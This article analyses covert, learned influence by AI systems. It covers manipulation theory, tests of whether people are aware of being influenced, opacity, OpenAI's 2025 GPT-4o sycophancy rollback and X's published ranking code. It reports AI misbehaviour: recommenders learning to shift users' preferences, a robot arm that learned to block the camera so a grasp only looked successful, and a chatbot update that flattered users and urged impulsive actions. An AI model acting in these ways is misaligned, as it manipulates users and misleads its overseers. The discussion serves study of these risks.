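# Awareness of AI influence that neither users nor developers understand

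## Learned influence and the tests that ask whether people know about it

Manipulation by artificial intelligence, a subject in AI ethics and AI safety, occurs when a system changes what people do, believe, want or feel by getting around their own judgement. Philosophers have argued for decades over what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and one well-known answer is that the target of manipulation does not know what is going on. Computer scientists have applied that answer to chatbots and to recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a user sees. It is harder to apply to these systems than to human manipulators, who usually understand their own methods. A machine-learning system can learn from data a way of influencing people that perhaps nobody can explain, including its users and the engineers who built it.

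### How training can produce influence that nobody planned

In a video app, for example, a recommender picks what each viewer sees next. Its builders chose the objective, which is the quantity that training increases, in this case watch time. They also chose the data, a log of which videos people saw and how long they stayed, but they did not choose the tactics. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, step by step, in whatever direction is associated with more watch time. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing the next video that nobody wrote by hand. The engineers can run the policy and measure watch time, but they cannot read it as they would read ordinary code. This lack of a description that a human can understand is usually called opacity.

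Influence is any change in a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mood that the system's output causes. The mechanism of influence is how the output causes that change, for example how features of the videos act on a viewer's psychology and lead them to watch for an extra hour.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses incentives to explain why a system built to predict and serve people's tastes would end up changing them. A system has an incentive for some behaviour, roughly, if that behaviour earns it a higher score during training. The paper's example is a recommender that steers people into a lengthy video series. Viewers who have already put hours into a series tend to carry on because of those hours (the sunk cost fallacy), even when they have lost interest. Their watch time raises the system's score whether or not they enjoy the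 series.

A recommender's incentive to change a viewer's habits depends on the period its score covers. Suppose a stand-alone film keeps a viewer for 20 minutes, and a similar film would do the same every night. The first episode of a series keeps her for only 15 minutes, but she then watches for 25 minutes on each of the next nine nights. The film produces more viewing on the first night, but over ten nights the series produces 15 + 9 × 25 = 240 minutes against the films' 200. Training that pushes up the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀, where rₜ is the number of minutes on night t, gives the policy credit for how tonight's choice affects the viewer's later habits, while training that pushes up r₁ alone does not. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the general point that optimising over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift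 users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Short horizons can also cause harm. Carroll and colleagues think incentives within a single recommendation probably contribute to the spread of clickbait and angry posts.

An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the data may be too thin or training may stop at a mediocre policy without discovering it. This is part of why prediction is hard. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper on recommenders that learn by trial and error, argues that it can be impossible to foresee exactly how such a system will influence users, but that the influence it learns typically follows from the reward its designers chose. So the builders of the video app could have guessed that people would watch more, but not that unfinished stories would be the reason.

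Chatbots have a version of the same problem. Asking people to judge every output is expensive, so engineers build a reward model that predicts human responses and use its predictions to select or train another model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted approval. Approval is a fair measure of quality unless something other than quality raises it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) describes a simulated robot arm trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The arm learned to hold its hand where it blocked the camera's view of the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Nobody had asked it to create a false impression, but training reinforced the behaviour because it scored well.

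Language models can also learn to manipulate people without such an incentive. They learn by imitating human text, some of which is manipulative, and Carroll and colleagues point out that they can learn to imitate the manipulation too.

### Why it should matter whether the person knows

The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make the main case for using awareness to separate manipulation from other influence. They define manipulation as hidden influence. In their wording, as quoted by Carroll and colleagues, a manipulator influences someone's decision-making "intentionally and covertly", by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides.

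The argument compares hidden influence with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the person. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint understands why and still makes the decision. Hidden influence is different because people can't weigh or prepare to resist a pressure they don't know about. A viewer who sees a five-second countdown to the next episode can find it annoying and reach for the remote. But if the app has picked this series because people like her rarely abandon one after the third episode, she doesn't know there is anything to resist.

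Carroll and colleagues adopt the idea and state it in terms of assent. Influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it. It is coercion if she explicitly did not assent and it succeeds anyway. It is manipulation only if it is covert.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require a manipulator who means to influence covertly, which is harder to apply to machines. The builders of the video app meant only to raise watch time. Carroll and colleagues therefore count a system as manipulative if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person intentionally and covertly. By intent, they mean only that the system's actions make sense as planning towards some objective, and they say explicitly that this does not excuse the designers. By their definition, a recommender that covertly influences people's moods to keep them watching manipulates them, whatever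 anyone at the company intended.

Some researchers dispute that manipulation has to be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) borrows the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for a viewing, which is manipulative even if buyers see through it. It also discusses the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, whose victims often know what is happening. Franklin and colleagues add guilt trips, and conclude that covertness is a good but sometimes unreliable proxy for manipulation. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that a person who sees the pressure and cannot resist it has been coerced, and that one who could resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply preserves the definition, but it stretches "coercion" to cover a subscriber worn down by a cancellation form.

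The video app produces a similarly awkward case. Suppose a viewer knows that the app hooks her on serials, has told it to stop, and watches anyway. Under the assent rule this is coercion. But Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines coercion as cutting someone's acceptable options down to one, and the viewer could close the app at any time. On Wood's account she is not being coerced. She is not being manipulated either, since she knows what is going on, and persuasion hardly fits her case.

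These cases suggest that manipulation need not be hidden. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that people have a special complaint about influence they cannot see. That claim is still current. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes the most dangerous and effective manipulation as the kind whose target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. Someone who accepts that manipulation can be open therefore still needs to know what makes an influence covert.

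### Two tests of covertness

Influence is covert when the person influenced is unaware of it, or of some specified part of it. The choice of part matters because a viewer may know that an app is meant to keep her watching but have no idea how it does so.

Carroll and colleagues define an influence as covert to the extent that the person is "unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change" their behavior, beliefs or preferences. This definition gives the actual-unawareness test. The test depends on how well the person currently understands the way the influence works, so an influence can be more or less covert.

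Franklin and colleagues quote the definition from an early version of the paper, in which the person is not aware of "the specific ways in which" the system is attempting the change. The published version replaces this phrase with "how". The revision may have been only stylistic, but a viewer must know more to count as aware under the early wording. A viewer who has read in a newspaper that the app shows people whatever keeps them hooked has some idea of how it affects her, and under the published wording she could claim a fair degree of awareness. But she doesn't know the specific ways, for instance that the app works on her through unfinished stories and that these hold her best late at night, so under the early wording the influence on her is almost entirely covert.

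The rest of the published paper tends to support the demanding reading. Carroll and colleagues suggest a possible proxy for covertness, which is to measure how far people fail to understand how the system works. A newspaper reader would not understand this well.

Under a second test, the counterfactual-disapproval test, influence is covert if the person would disapprove of it on becoming fully aware of it. The reasoning is that ignorance alone may not be the problem, since people seldom know how a song or a friend's enthusiasm affects them, and few would mind finding out. This test is a reconstruction from related ideas in the literature, not the definition that Carroll and colleagues give. But one of their objections to covert influence is that people cannot consent to what they do not know about, and it is natural to then ask whether they would have consented.

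The nearest wording from a developer is in Anthropic's published constitution for its language model Claude, which describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". The constitution defines manipulation without a hypothetical of this kind, as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) does use a hypothetical for manipulation and calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. But this definition depends on whether people would endorse the choice, and a person might stand by a choice while resenting how she came to make it.

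*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) comes closer to identifying what the test should ask people to judge. It argues that people have preferences about what causes their preferences to change. Someone might welcome a new taste that came from reading but object to the same taste if it came from an outside party working on them. Asking whether people would object to the cause of a change if they understood it, as in Anthropic's hypothetical, is roughly the counterfactual-disapproval test.

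The video app's influence on a user can be highly covert by the actual-unawareness test but not covert at all by the counterfactual-disapproval test. A nurse, for example, watches serials after night shifts until she falls asleep. She has no idea that the recommender has learned to show her unfinished stories, but if someone explained it to her in full, she would laugh and say that this is what she uses the app for.

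Suppose a viewer has studied the recommender closely. He knows about the unfinished stories and their effect on him, resents it, and keeps watching. The actual-unawareness test does not count this influence as covert, but the counterfactual-disapproval test does, because he is fully aware of it and disapproves. It is strange to call an influence covert when its target understands it so well. A defender could fix this by adding the requirement that the person be unaware at present, but the test would then be a narrower version of its rival, requiring both that the person be unaware and that they would disapprove if they knew. Or one could accept the result and admit that the test tracks objectionable influence rather than hidden influence. That would fit the 2022 paper on meta-preferences, which holds that a person can be the target of manipulation while knowing about it and how it works.

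The counterfactual test is harder to apply to influence on preferences, because it is unclear whether the person's earlier or later disapproval should count. Before she installed the app, the nurse might have hated the idea of a machine that trains her to need a cliffhanger at bedtime, but a year later she likes cliffhangers. If the recommender has shifted her tastes towards what it can easily supply, it may also have shifted the standard by which she would judge it. The same full explanation could have led her to disapprove before she used the app and leave her indifferent a year later.

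All of these verdicts rest on the stipulation that the recommender works through unfinished stories. Someone must have discovered this before the nurse can be ignorant of it or the second viewer can resent it. For a real system, nobody may have that knowledge. Carroll and colleagues warn that black-box models may use manipulative strategies that their designers do not understand. The actual-unawareness test measures how far a person is from knowing how the influence works, and the counterfactual-disapproval test depends on whether she would disapprove if she knew. It is unclear what result either test gives when nobody knows.

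## What a person could be aware of

A viewer who asks the video app's makers to tell her everything about how it influences her could mean several things. The company could answer some of them in a line on its help page but could not answer others at all. Carroll and colleagues face a similar problem in defining covertness. A person may not know how a system makes its decisions, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating, and Carroll and colleagues find it "unclear which ones, if any, should be essential" to the definition. They doubt that one answer would fit every context.

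For the video app there are at least seven things to know, and they differ in who could know them.

| What there is to know | In the video app | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| That a system is operating | A program picks the videos, rather than an editor or the order of upload | Builders and users |
| Its objective | Training pushed up watch time | Builders, who chose it; users, if the company tells them |
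| Who gains | The company sells advertising against the extra minutes | The company; users, if they hear of it or guess |
| That it changes people, and in which direction | Viewers drift towards serials and later bedtimes | Builders, once they have measured it; users, if someone publishes the result |
| The policy's rule | Which viewing histories lead to which videos | Perhaps nobody: builders have the numbers but no readable description |
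| The mechanism of influence | What it is about unfinished stories that keeps people watching | Nobody, until someone studies the viewers |
| That this item, now, is an instance | Tonight's episode came up because of its hold on her | Usually nobody |

People can easily confuse what a system maximises with who benefits from it. A viewer may know that an app maximises watch time and see this as a service to her, because she assumes that watching longer means she is enjoying it more. She does not realise that the company sells her extra viewing time to advertisers.

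The effect on people is harder to find out. Even a program that anyone could read would not reveal it, because how viewers change depends on the viewers. The builders have to measure it, for instance by giving some people the recommender and others a plain list of new videos, then comparing the two groups after a few months. A viewer may notice that she goes to bed later than she used to. But if she has also started a new job, she can't tell whether the job or the app is responsible, because she doesn't know when she would have gone to bed without the app.

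The policy's rule is also distinct from the mechanism of influence, and a person can know one without the other. Suppose engineers worked out that, after eleven at night, the policy puts the third episode of a serial at the top of the screen for viewers who have finished the first two. They still wouldn't know why those viewers watch it. The viewers might carry on because of the hours they have already put in, because they want to know how the story ends, or because they are too tired to look for anything else. To find out, someone would have to study the viewers. Similarly, a viewer could understand the sunk cost fallacy and still not know which videos the app will show her.

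To know that tonight's episode is an instance of the influence, she would need to know most of this and also have an idea of what the app would have shown her if it had not learned to exploit unfinished stories. She would need the comparison because a recommender that had never learned to do this would also show a serial at the top of the screen to somebody who loves serials.

### Secrecy of intent and secrecy of means

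*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework that collects reasons why influence may be unethical, makes a coarser division. It distinguishes secrecy of intent, where a person is not fully aware that someone means to influence her, from secrecy of means, where she is not fully aware of how she is being influenced. Its example of hidden intent is a deepfake video made to shift public opinion. Its example of hidden means is a social media recommender whose user may know that it maximises her time on the platform, but not that it does so partly by occasionally recommending something slightly more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

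Openness about intent would let the video app's viewer know the objective and perhaps who benefits. The means would include the rule and the mechanism. The effect on her bedtime may be what she would most like to know, but it doesn't fit well under either heading, because nobody intended it and it is a result of the influence rather than a means to it.

The word "secrecy" also fits learned influence awkwardly. Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors describe an "information asymmetry" as central to secrecy, meaning that the influencer has more information than the person influenced. The company can know more than the viewer about the objective, but if it cannot describe the learned rule, it knows little more about that rule than she does. The influence then meets only half of the account, because she is not fully aware of the means but there is little asymmetry between her and the company. One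 could reply that the recommender itself is the influencer, and that the information is somewhere in its numbers. That may be so, but a con artist has information in a much fuller sense.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk asks what has to remain hidden if manipulation is hidden influence. He offers three candidates: the intended outcome, the precise psychological mechanism, and how the influence came about. He points out that the last would make any influence from generative AI manipulative unless someone disclosed that it came from AI. A chatbot that posed as a person and told a user to take an umbrella would then be manipulating the user, but the same advice would not be manipulative if it were labelled as AI-generated.

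The other candidates also have problems. If the intended outcome must be hidden, the video app's influence is not covert once the company admits that it is trying to keep people watching. If the psychological mechanism must be hidden, the app's influence is covert, but so is that of nearly every film on it, since few people know why a particular piece of music makes them cry. Whether the app's influence counts as covert therefore depends in large part on which candidate one picks, regardless of what the app does.

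### Types of influence and single instances

Philosophers who write about nudges have drawn a further distinction. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) compares two ways an authority might get people to eat better. In one, a school cafeteria puts the healthy food early in the line, because students tend to take what they reach first. In the other, a government splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly.

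The carrots make most people far more nervous than the cafeteria does. People would still object to the carrots if the government announced the policy in advance, so secrecy about the policy can't be the reason. Such an announcement would provide what Bovens calls type interference transparency, which means that people know what kind of technique the authority uses on them. The cafeteria also has what he calls token interference transparency. A student can recognise the particular instance in front of her, because she can see that the apples come before the cream puffs. A television viewer can't see the carrots without special equipment.

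Bovens requires only that a watchful, ordinary person could in principle spot each instance of the manipulation. He doesn't ask for a sign next to the apples explaining the trick, because such techniques work best when people aren't thinking about them. He considers the reply that watchdogs with sophisticated equipment would monitor the government, but finds it insufficient because people also want to be able to unmask the manipulation themselves.

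The video app can fairly easily be transparent about the type of influence by saying "We choose videos that keep people watching." Its single instances are more like the carrots. The viewer sees the episode at the top of her screen, much as the student sees the apples. But every list has something at the top, and this episode would be an instance of the influence because of the reason it is there, which she won't discover by looking harder. Bovens's watchdogs would also find the app harder to check. The right equipment can find a spliced frame, but a recording of the screen would not show which recommendations were placed there because of a cliffhanger. A patient viewer might grow suspicious after the third serial in a week, but she probably wouldn't learn much more by watching closely.

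*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) further divides what a person could know about a nudge into three kinds of fact. Environmental facts describe the setting, such as healthy food being at eye level. Effect facts describe how the setting may affect people's choices. Nudger facts are that someone arranged the setting, knowing its effect, in order to influence people. Each kind can be general, about what often happens, or specific, about a particular shelf in a particular cafeteria.

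With learned influence, the specific nudger fact is false. Nobody put the serial at the top of the screen knowing that unfinished stories hold people. At most a general version is true, namely that the company trained a system to keep people watching and expected it to find some way to do so. A viewer who knows this is not missing a fact about who planned tonight's recommendation, because nobody planned it.

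De Marco and Douglas also argue against the assumption that people must be able to notice an influence in order to resist it easily. This matters because the case for caring about hidden influence rests partly on the idea that people can't resist a pressure they don't know about. In their example, the head of a company has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level without telling the office staff. Jacob has avoided such food for years, so he finds something healthier. Liliana is on a diet and feels tempted, but she reminds herself of her plan and walks on. Neither knows that the placement was deliberate or that it might affect them. One could object that they resisted a snack, not the nudge, because resisting a nudge requires an intention to act against it. De Marco and Douglas reply that, if resistance meant this, it would be hard to see why the ease of resisting a nudge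 should matter morally. A nudge with a tiny effect, which people easily and regularly acted against, would still count as hard to resist if they couldn't tell it was there.

This seems right for snacks, and for some of what the video app does. Someone who leaves her tablet in the kitchen at eleven every night is protected from cliffhangers even if she has never heard of them. But Jacob and Liliana both start with a settled goal that the nudge works against. If the recommender gradually changes what a viewer wants from her evenings, it may weaken the goal that would have led her to leave the tablet in the kitchen. Being unaware of the influence is more dangerous in that case, and the most important thing for her to know is which way she is changing.

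### Why asking people is a weak measure

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for caution when asking people what they are aware of. People may be wrong about how a system works, and a question about a particular influence may suggest the answer. Survey researchers call the tendency to say yes to whatever a question suggests acquiescence bias. For example, a viewer asked "Has the app got you watching more serials?" may recall the serials they watched and say yes.

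An older and deeper worry about self-reports is that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They found that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, of their own response, or that one affected the other. Similarly, the viewer might not notice the countdown to the next episode, or that her evenings have grown longer, or that the countdown has anything to do with it.

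In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, shoppers judged a row of stockings. They chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost, whichever item was there. Asked for their reasons, they talked about the fabric and other qualities, and none mentioned position. In another experiment, people read lists of words, answered questions, and then said whether the words had influenced their answers. Their replies bore little relation to the measured influence.

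How far this generalises is still in dispute. Critics objected early on that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes they said people can't report, and a reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that its subjects could access theirs. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited work in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental research programme was continuing it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines the stocking study and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to reveal. None of this makes a questionnaire a reliable way to detect influence, because the shoppers did not report a cause that plainly affected their choice.

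The experimenters could mark those answers wrong because they knew about the effect of position. Someone surveying the video app's viewers may have no known cause to check their answers against. If a viewer says the app's clever thumbnails keep her watching, and nobody has worked out how the app holds her attention, no one can tell whether she is aware of the influence or has made up a plausible story.

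Questions can also presuppose something that the person has never heard of. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users the difference between their filtered news feeds and the unfiltered versions. More than half had not known that an algorithm was filtering the feed, so a question about its objective or tactics would have made no sense to them. Participants often blamed their friends for missing stories, supposing that the friends had decided to leave them out. The proportion has probably changed after a decade of public argument about algorithms, and 40 people were too few to estimate it for Facebook as a whole. But the study shows that people can mistake a system's influence for the doing of someone they know.

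Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 for *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of which manipulative replies people notice. Each read eleven scenarios, with a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, and said whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one found unrequested product recommendations manipulative, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 picked out the reply that padded a simple answer to prolong the conversation, and only 17 picked out excessive flattery. People who thought they understood the technology well did not clearly do better.

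These counts probably overstate how often people would notice manipulation in ordinary use, where nobody sets a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and asks whether something is wrong. One participant who missed the flattery said, after hearing the explanation, that she "would have been subtly influenced". The counts also mix noticing a tactic with judging it manipulative. Another participant felt that a chatbot's personal question had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but he would not call it manipulative, so he was counted as having missed it. Still, the pattern is suggestive. Almost everybody caught the reply in which someone was evidently trying to sell something, while about half missed the tactics that look like good manners. A single awareness score covering both would hide this difference.

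### What opacity removes

The full awareness that the counterfactual-disapproval test imagines has several parts, and a person might react differently to each. The nurse who falls asleep to serials after night shifts may shrug when told that the app maximises watch time and that advertisers pay for it, because she had assumed as much. She may laugh when told how unfinished stories work on her. But suppose the company has also found that viewers with her habits lose 40 minutes of sleep a night. She might mind that a great deal, and the company could tell her about it without knowing how the recommender causes it.

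If even the developers don't understand how a system chooses videos, users can't be aware of the rule its policy follows. They usually can't identify single instances of influence either, because that would require knowing why the system chose each video. The mechanism by which the videos affect viewers is harder to find, since researchers don't know which features to study, but they can still experiment on the effects of cliffhangers. The company can already tell its users that a system is operating, what its objective is and who gains from it. It can also measure the overall direction in which viewers change without understanding how the model works internally.

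## What builders know about how their systems influence people

The company behind the video app knows things about its recommender that no viewer does. It chose the objective, holds the viewing log, and designed the architecture, which is the layout of calculations that turns a viewing history into a list of videos. Its engineers also have the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they can run the model on any viewing history and see what it recommends. They can also measure outcomes, such as how long people watch and how many cancel.

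The engineers usually lack a description, in human concepts, of which features of the videos influence which viewers, and why. The recommender's weights determine what it shows, but no single weight represents a concept such as "unfinished story", and none describes the viewers.

A company may also avoid measuring effects that it could measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that clear evidence of manipulation would probably hurt the company if it became public, so builders have little reason to look for it.

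### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons people may not understand an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret. The people it affects may not be trained to read code. Or even experts with full access may be unable to understand it, because machine learning combines a very large number of variables in ways that don't match how people reason. Burrell calls all three opacity, but the third is the only case in which nobody has a description that a human could understand.

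One of her examples is a spam filter that gives each word a number and adds the numbers up. Anyone can read the list of words and numbers, but nothing in it corresponds to the thought by which a person recognises a scam letter, that a stranger is promising a fortune in return for a small payment. Such a filter is also tiny by current standards.

Secrecy, lack of training and scale call for different remedies. Publication addresses secrecy. Teaching, or experts who explain the code to everyone else, can make up for a lack of training. These remedies do little about scale, because the company's own engineers already have the code and the training. When a company says it can't explain its recommender, it is worth asking which of the three it means. If it won't reveal the recommender's objective, that is secrecy, however complicated the model is.

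In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the whole system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual machine and data.

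The video app's engineers wrote the training code, and if they keep records they can replay last night's recommendation and recover the score that each video received. But they mostly can't explain those scores at the level a viewer would care about. A replay would show how much higher the serial scored than a documentary, but not whether it did so because it was unfinished, because it was short, or because of some combination that has no name.

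### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, without recognising that it changed how the chatbot influenced people. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that this went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter statement from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

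OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

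OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. None of them flagged sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about tone and style, but several said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. Its managers had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results, and they decided to release the update.

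OpenAI's A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which a flattering model can be expected to improve. So the influence may well have shown up in the test as better results. Testing more users would not have helped, because the outcome OpenAI measured was close to the approval that training had been pushing up. The builders had the objective, the data, the weights and the measured outcomes, and they still misread what the update did.

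The testers did better, although they had no measurement of the problem and no name for it, only a sense that something was wrong with the conversations. This suggests that people can sometimes notice a learned tactic without knowing anything about the model's weights. Flattery is an easy case, though, because everyone already knows what it is. OpenAI wrote a sycophancy test after the rollback, once it knew what to test for, but it could not have written one for a tactic nobody had thought of.

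The episode provides limited evidence. The account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. The account also explains only how training produced the agreeable answers. It includes no measurements of how those answers affected the people who read them, such as how many quit a job or picked a fight with the chatbot's encouragement.

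### What outsiders can learn from X's code

Social media companies usually keep their recommenders secret. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major network to have published parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The releases show what remains unknown when a recommender is partly public.

| Release | What X published | What it left out |
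|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code, including hand-written rules and how much each kind of reaction counted | The weights of its machine-learning models |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking system built around a large neural network | The trained model, its training data and how much each reaction counted |
| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run | The full-size model and how much each reaction counted |
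| August 2026 | How much each reaction counts, filters, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model | Systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules |

Fortune (2023) reported that the first release of Twitter's code left the machine-learning models that assess tweets undefined. Carroll and colleagues considered the missing weights the most important component for anyone checking for manipulation. Readers could still find decisions that somebody had written down. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, collected examples, including a rule that could double a paying subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among people who did. Musk had promised to keep the code up to date, but according to Social Media Today, the company never did.

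X (2026) reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most other hand-made rules from its system. A neural network called Phoenix, adapted from the company's Grok language model, uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what she is likely to do with each new post. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions were moving out of the "view or understanding of even the internal engineers". He doesn't work at X, so this is a judgement about neural networks, but it fits the company's own description. Publishing the code therefore explains less about the newer system's decisions than about those of the older one, which was partly secret and partly readable.

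One part of the new system is simple. Phoenix estimates the probability that the viewer will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system then multiplies each probability by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

In January X withheld the coefficients w, citing security reasons. Readers could therefore trace the structure of the feed but not how the algorithm evaluated content (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). X published the coefficients in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for a report.

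Many people immediately misread the numbers to mean that a single report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that each coefficient multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of what people have done. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large coefficient to affect the score at all. Anyone could read the file, but many readers still drew a false conclusion from it, which is Burrell's problem of expertise.

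A small example shows how much a reader can learn by applying the formula correctly. Suppose Phoenix predicts that a viewer will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.002. For post B, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02. The probability of a report is 0.00005 for both, and the other actions don't matter.

A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.002 − 234 × 0.00005 = 0.048

B: 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.00005 = 0.118

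Post B scores much higher because the viewer is more likely to reply to it. But she might reply because the author is an old friend or because the post enrages her, and the formula treats these alike. The formula doesn't show why Phoenix predicts a reply, which depends on the network's learned weights. A platform could satisfy a law requiring it to disclose its main ranking parameters by publishing numbers like these, without explaining the prediction.

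Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said he wanted the public to be able to answer "Why am I seeing this post?" for themselves, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Readers can now give part of an answer, which is that the post scored well because a reply was likely. They can also see some adjustments that people at X wrote by hand. Antipov describes one that multiplies by 0.75 the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and another that cuts the score of an author who keeps reappearing.

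After X's January release, Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, complained to Engadget that he had the code but not the model needed to run it. X has since released its small model, and Slashdot quotes Coleman as saying that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. ETV Bharat reports that researchers with early access trained and ran the Phoenix scorer independently. A researcher could take an invented user's history, add ten furious replies to political posts, and see whether the model now ranks political posts higher.

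But she would be studying a model related to X's recommender, not the recommender itself. The model released in May has two layers, and a model that she trained herself would have learned from different data, so either could have learned different patterns from the one that ranks the real feed. Antipov mentions training code, synthetic data and scaled-down configurations in the August release, but not the trained weights of the model in use. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking, so that spammers couldn't learn to evade them.

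Publishing the real weights would put outside researchers in roughly the same position as X's engineers. They could run experiments on the actual policy, which is much better than guessing from a copy, but they still couldn't read its rule from the weights. Neither group could tell from the weights how the system changes users over time. Phoenix predicts actions such as replying to a post, and none of the actions X lists measures whether someone is angrier a month later.

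### Systems with no concept of influence

Carroll and colleagues explain why a system that changes people may not contain a representation of the change. When people describe manipulation, they separate a person's preferences from her beliefs, and both from the system that acts on her. A machine-learning system may divide up the world differently, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence anyone, even though influence is the result. They add that translating between its concepts and human ones could take an infeasible amount of computation or be impossible.

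On the video app, long viewing sessions might tend to follow a pattern in which someone has finished two episodes with only a short gap between them and dimmed her screen. Training might then produce an internal quantity that rises with this pattern and makes the app more likely to suggest a third episode. An engineer who found this quantity might label it "tired and hooked", but it might also rise for a parent feeding a baby at night and stay low for a tired teenager with a bright screen. Perhaps no English phrase would fit it exactly. The recommender would still keep people up late, even though it had no variable for being tired or hooked.

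However, systems do sometimes arrive at concepts that people share, and Carroll and colleagues cite some of the evidence for this. Agents that learned to play a capture-the-flag video game developed internal activity that tracked the flag's status. Language models trained only on the written moves of a board game came to represent the position on the board. But the flag and the board position largely determine what happens next in these games, so almost any good predictor would need them. It's less clear that every good predictor of watch time would need the concept "susceptible to cliffhangers".

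The influence may come from the development process rather than the model itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training and adjusting a recommender could favour long-term manipulation even if each version optimises only a short-term measure. Suppose the video app's company trains ten versions a year, each of which predicts only how long someone will watch the next video. The company keeps whichever version has the most active viewers after three months. Over several years, this will tend to select versions that change people's habits, although none of them contains anything like a plan to do so. Someone who inspected the current model would find a predictor of watch time, so the company's records of which versions it kept, and why, would be more informative.

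### What researchers can find inside a model

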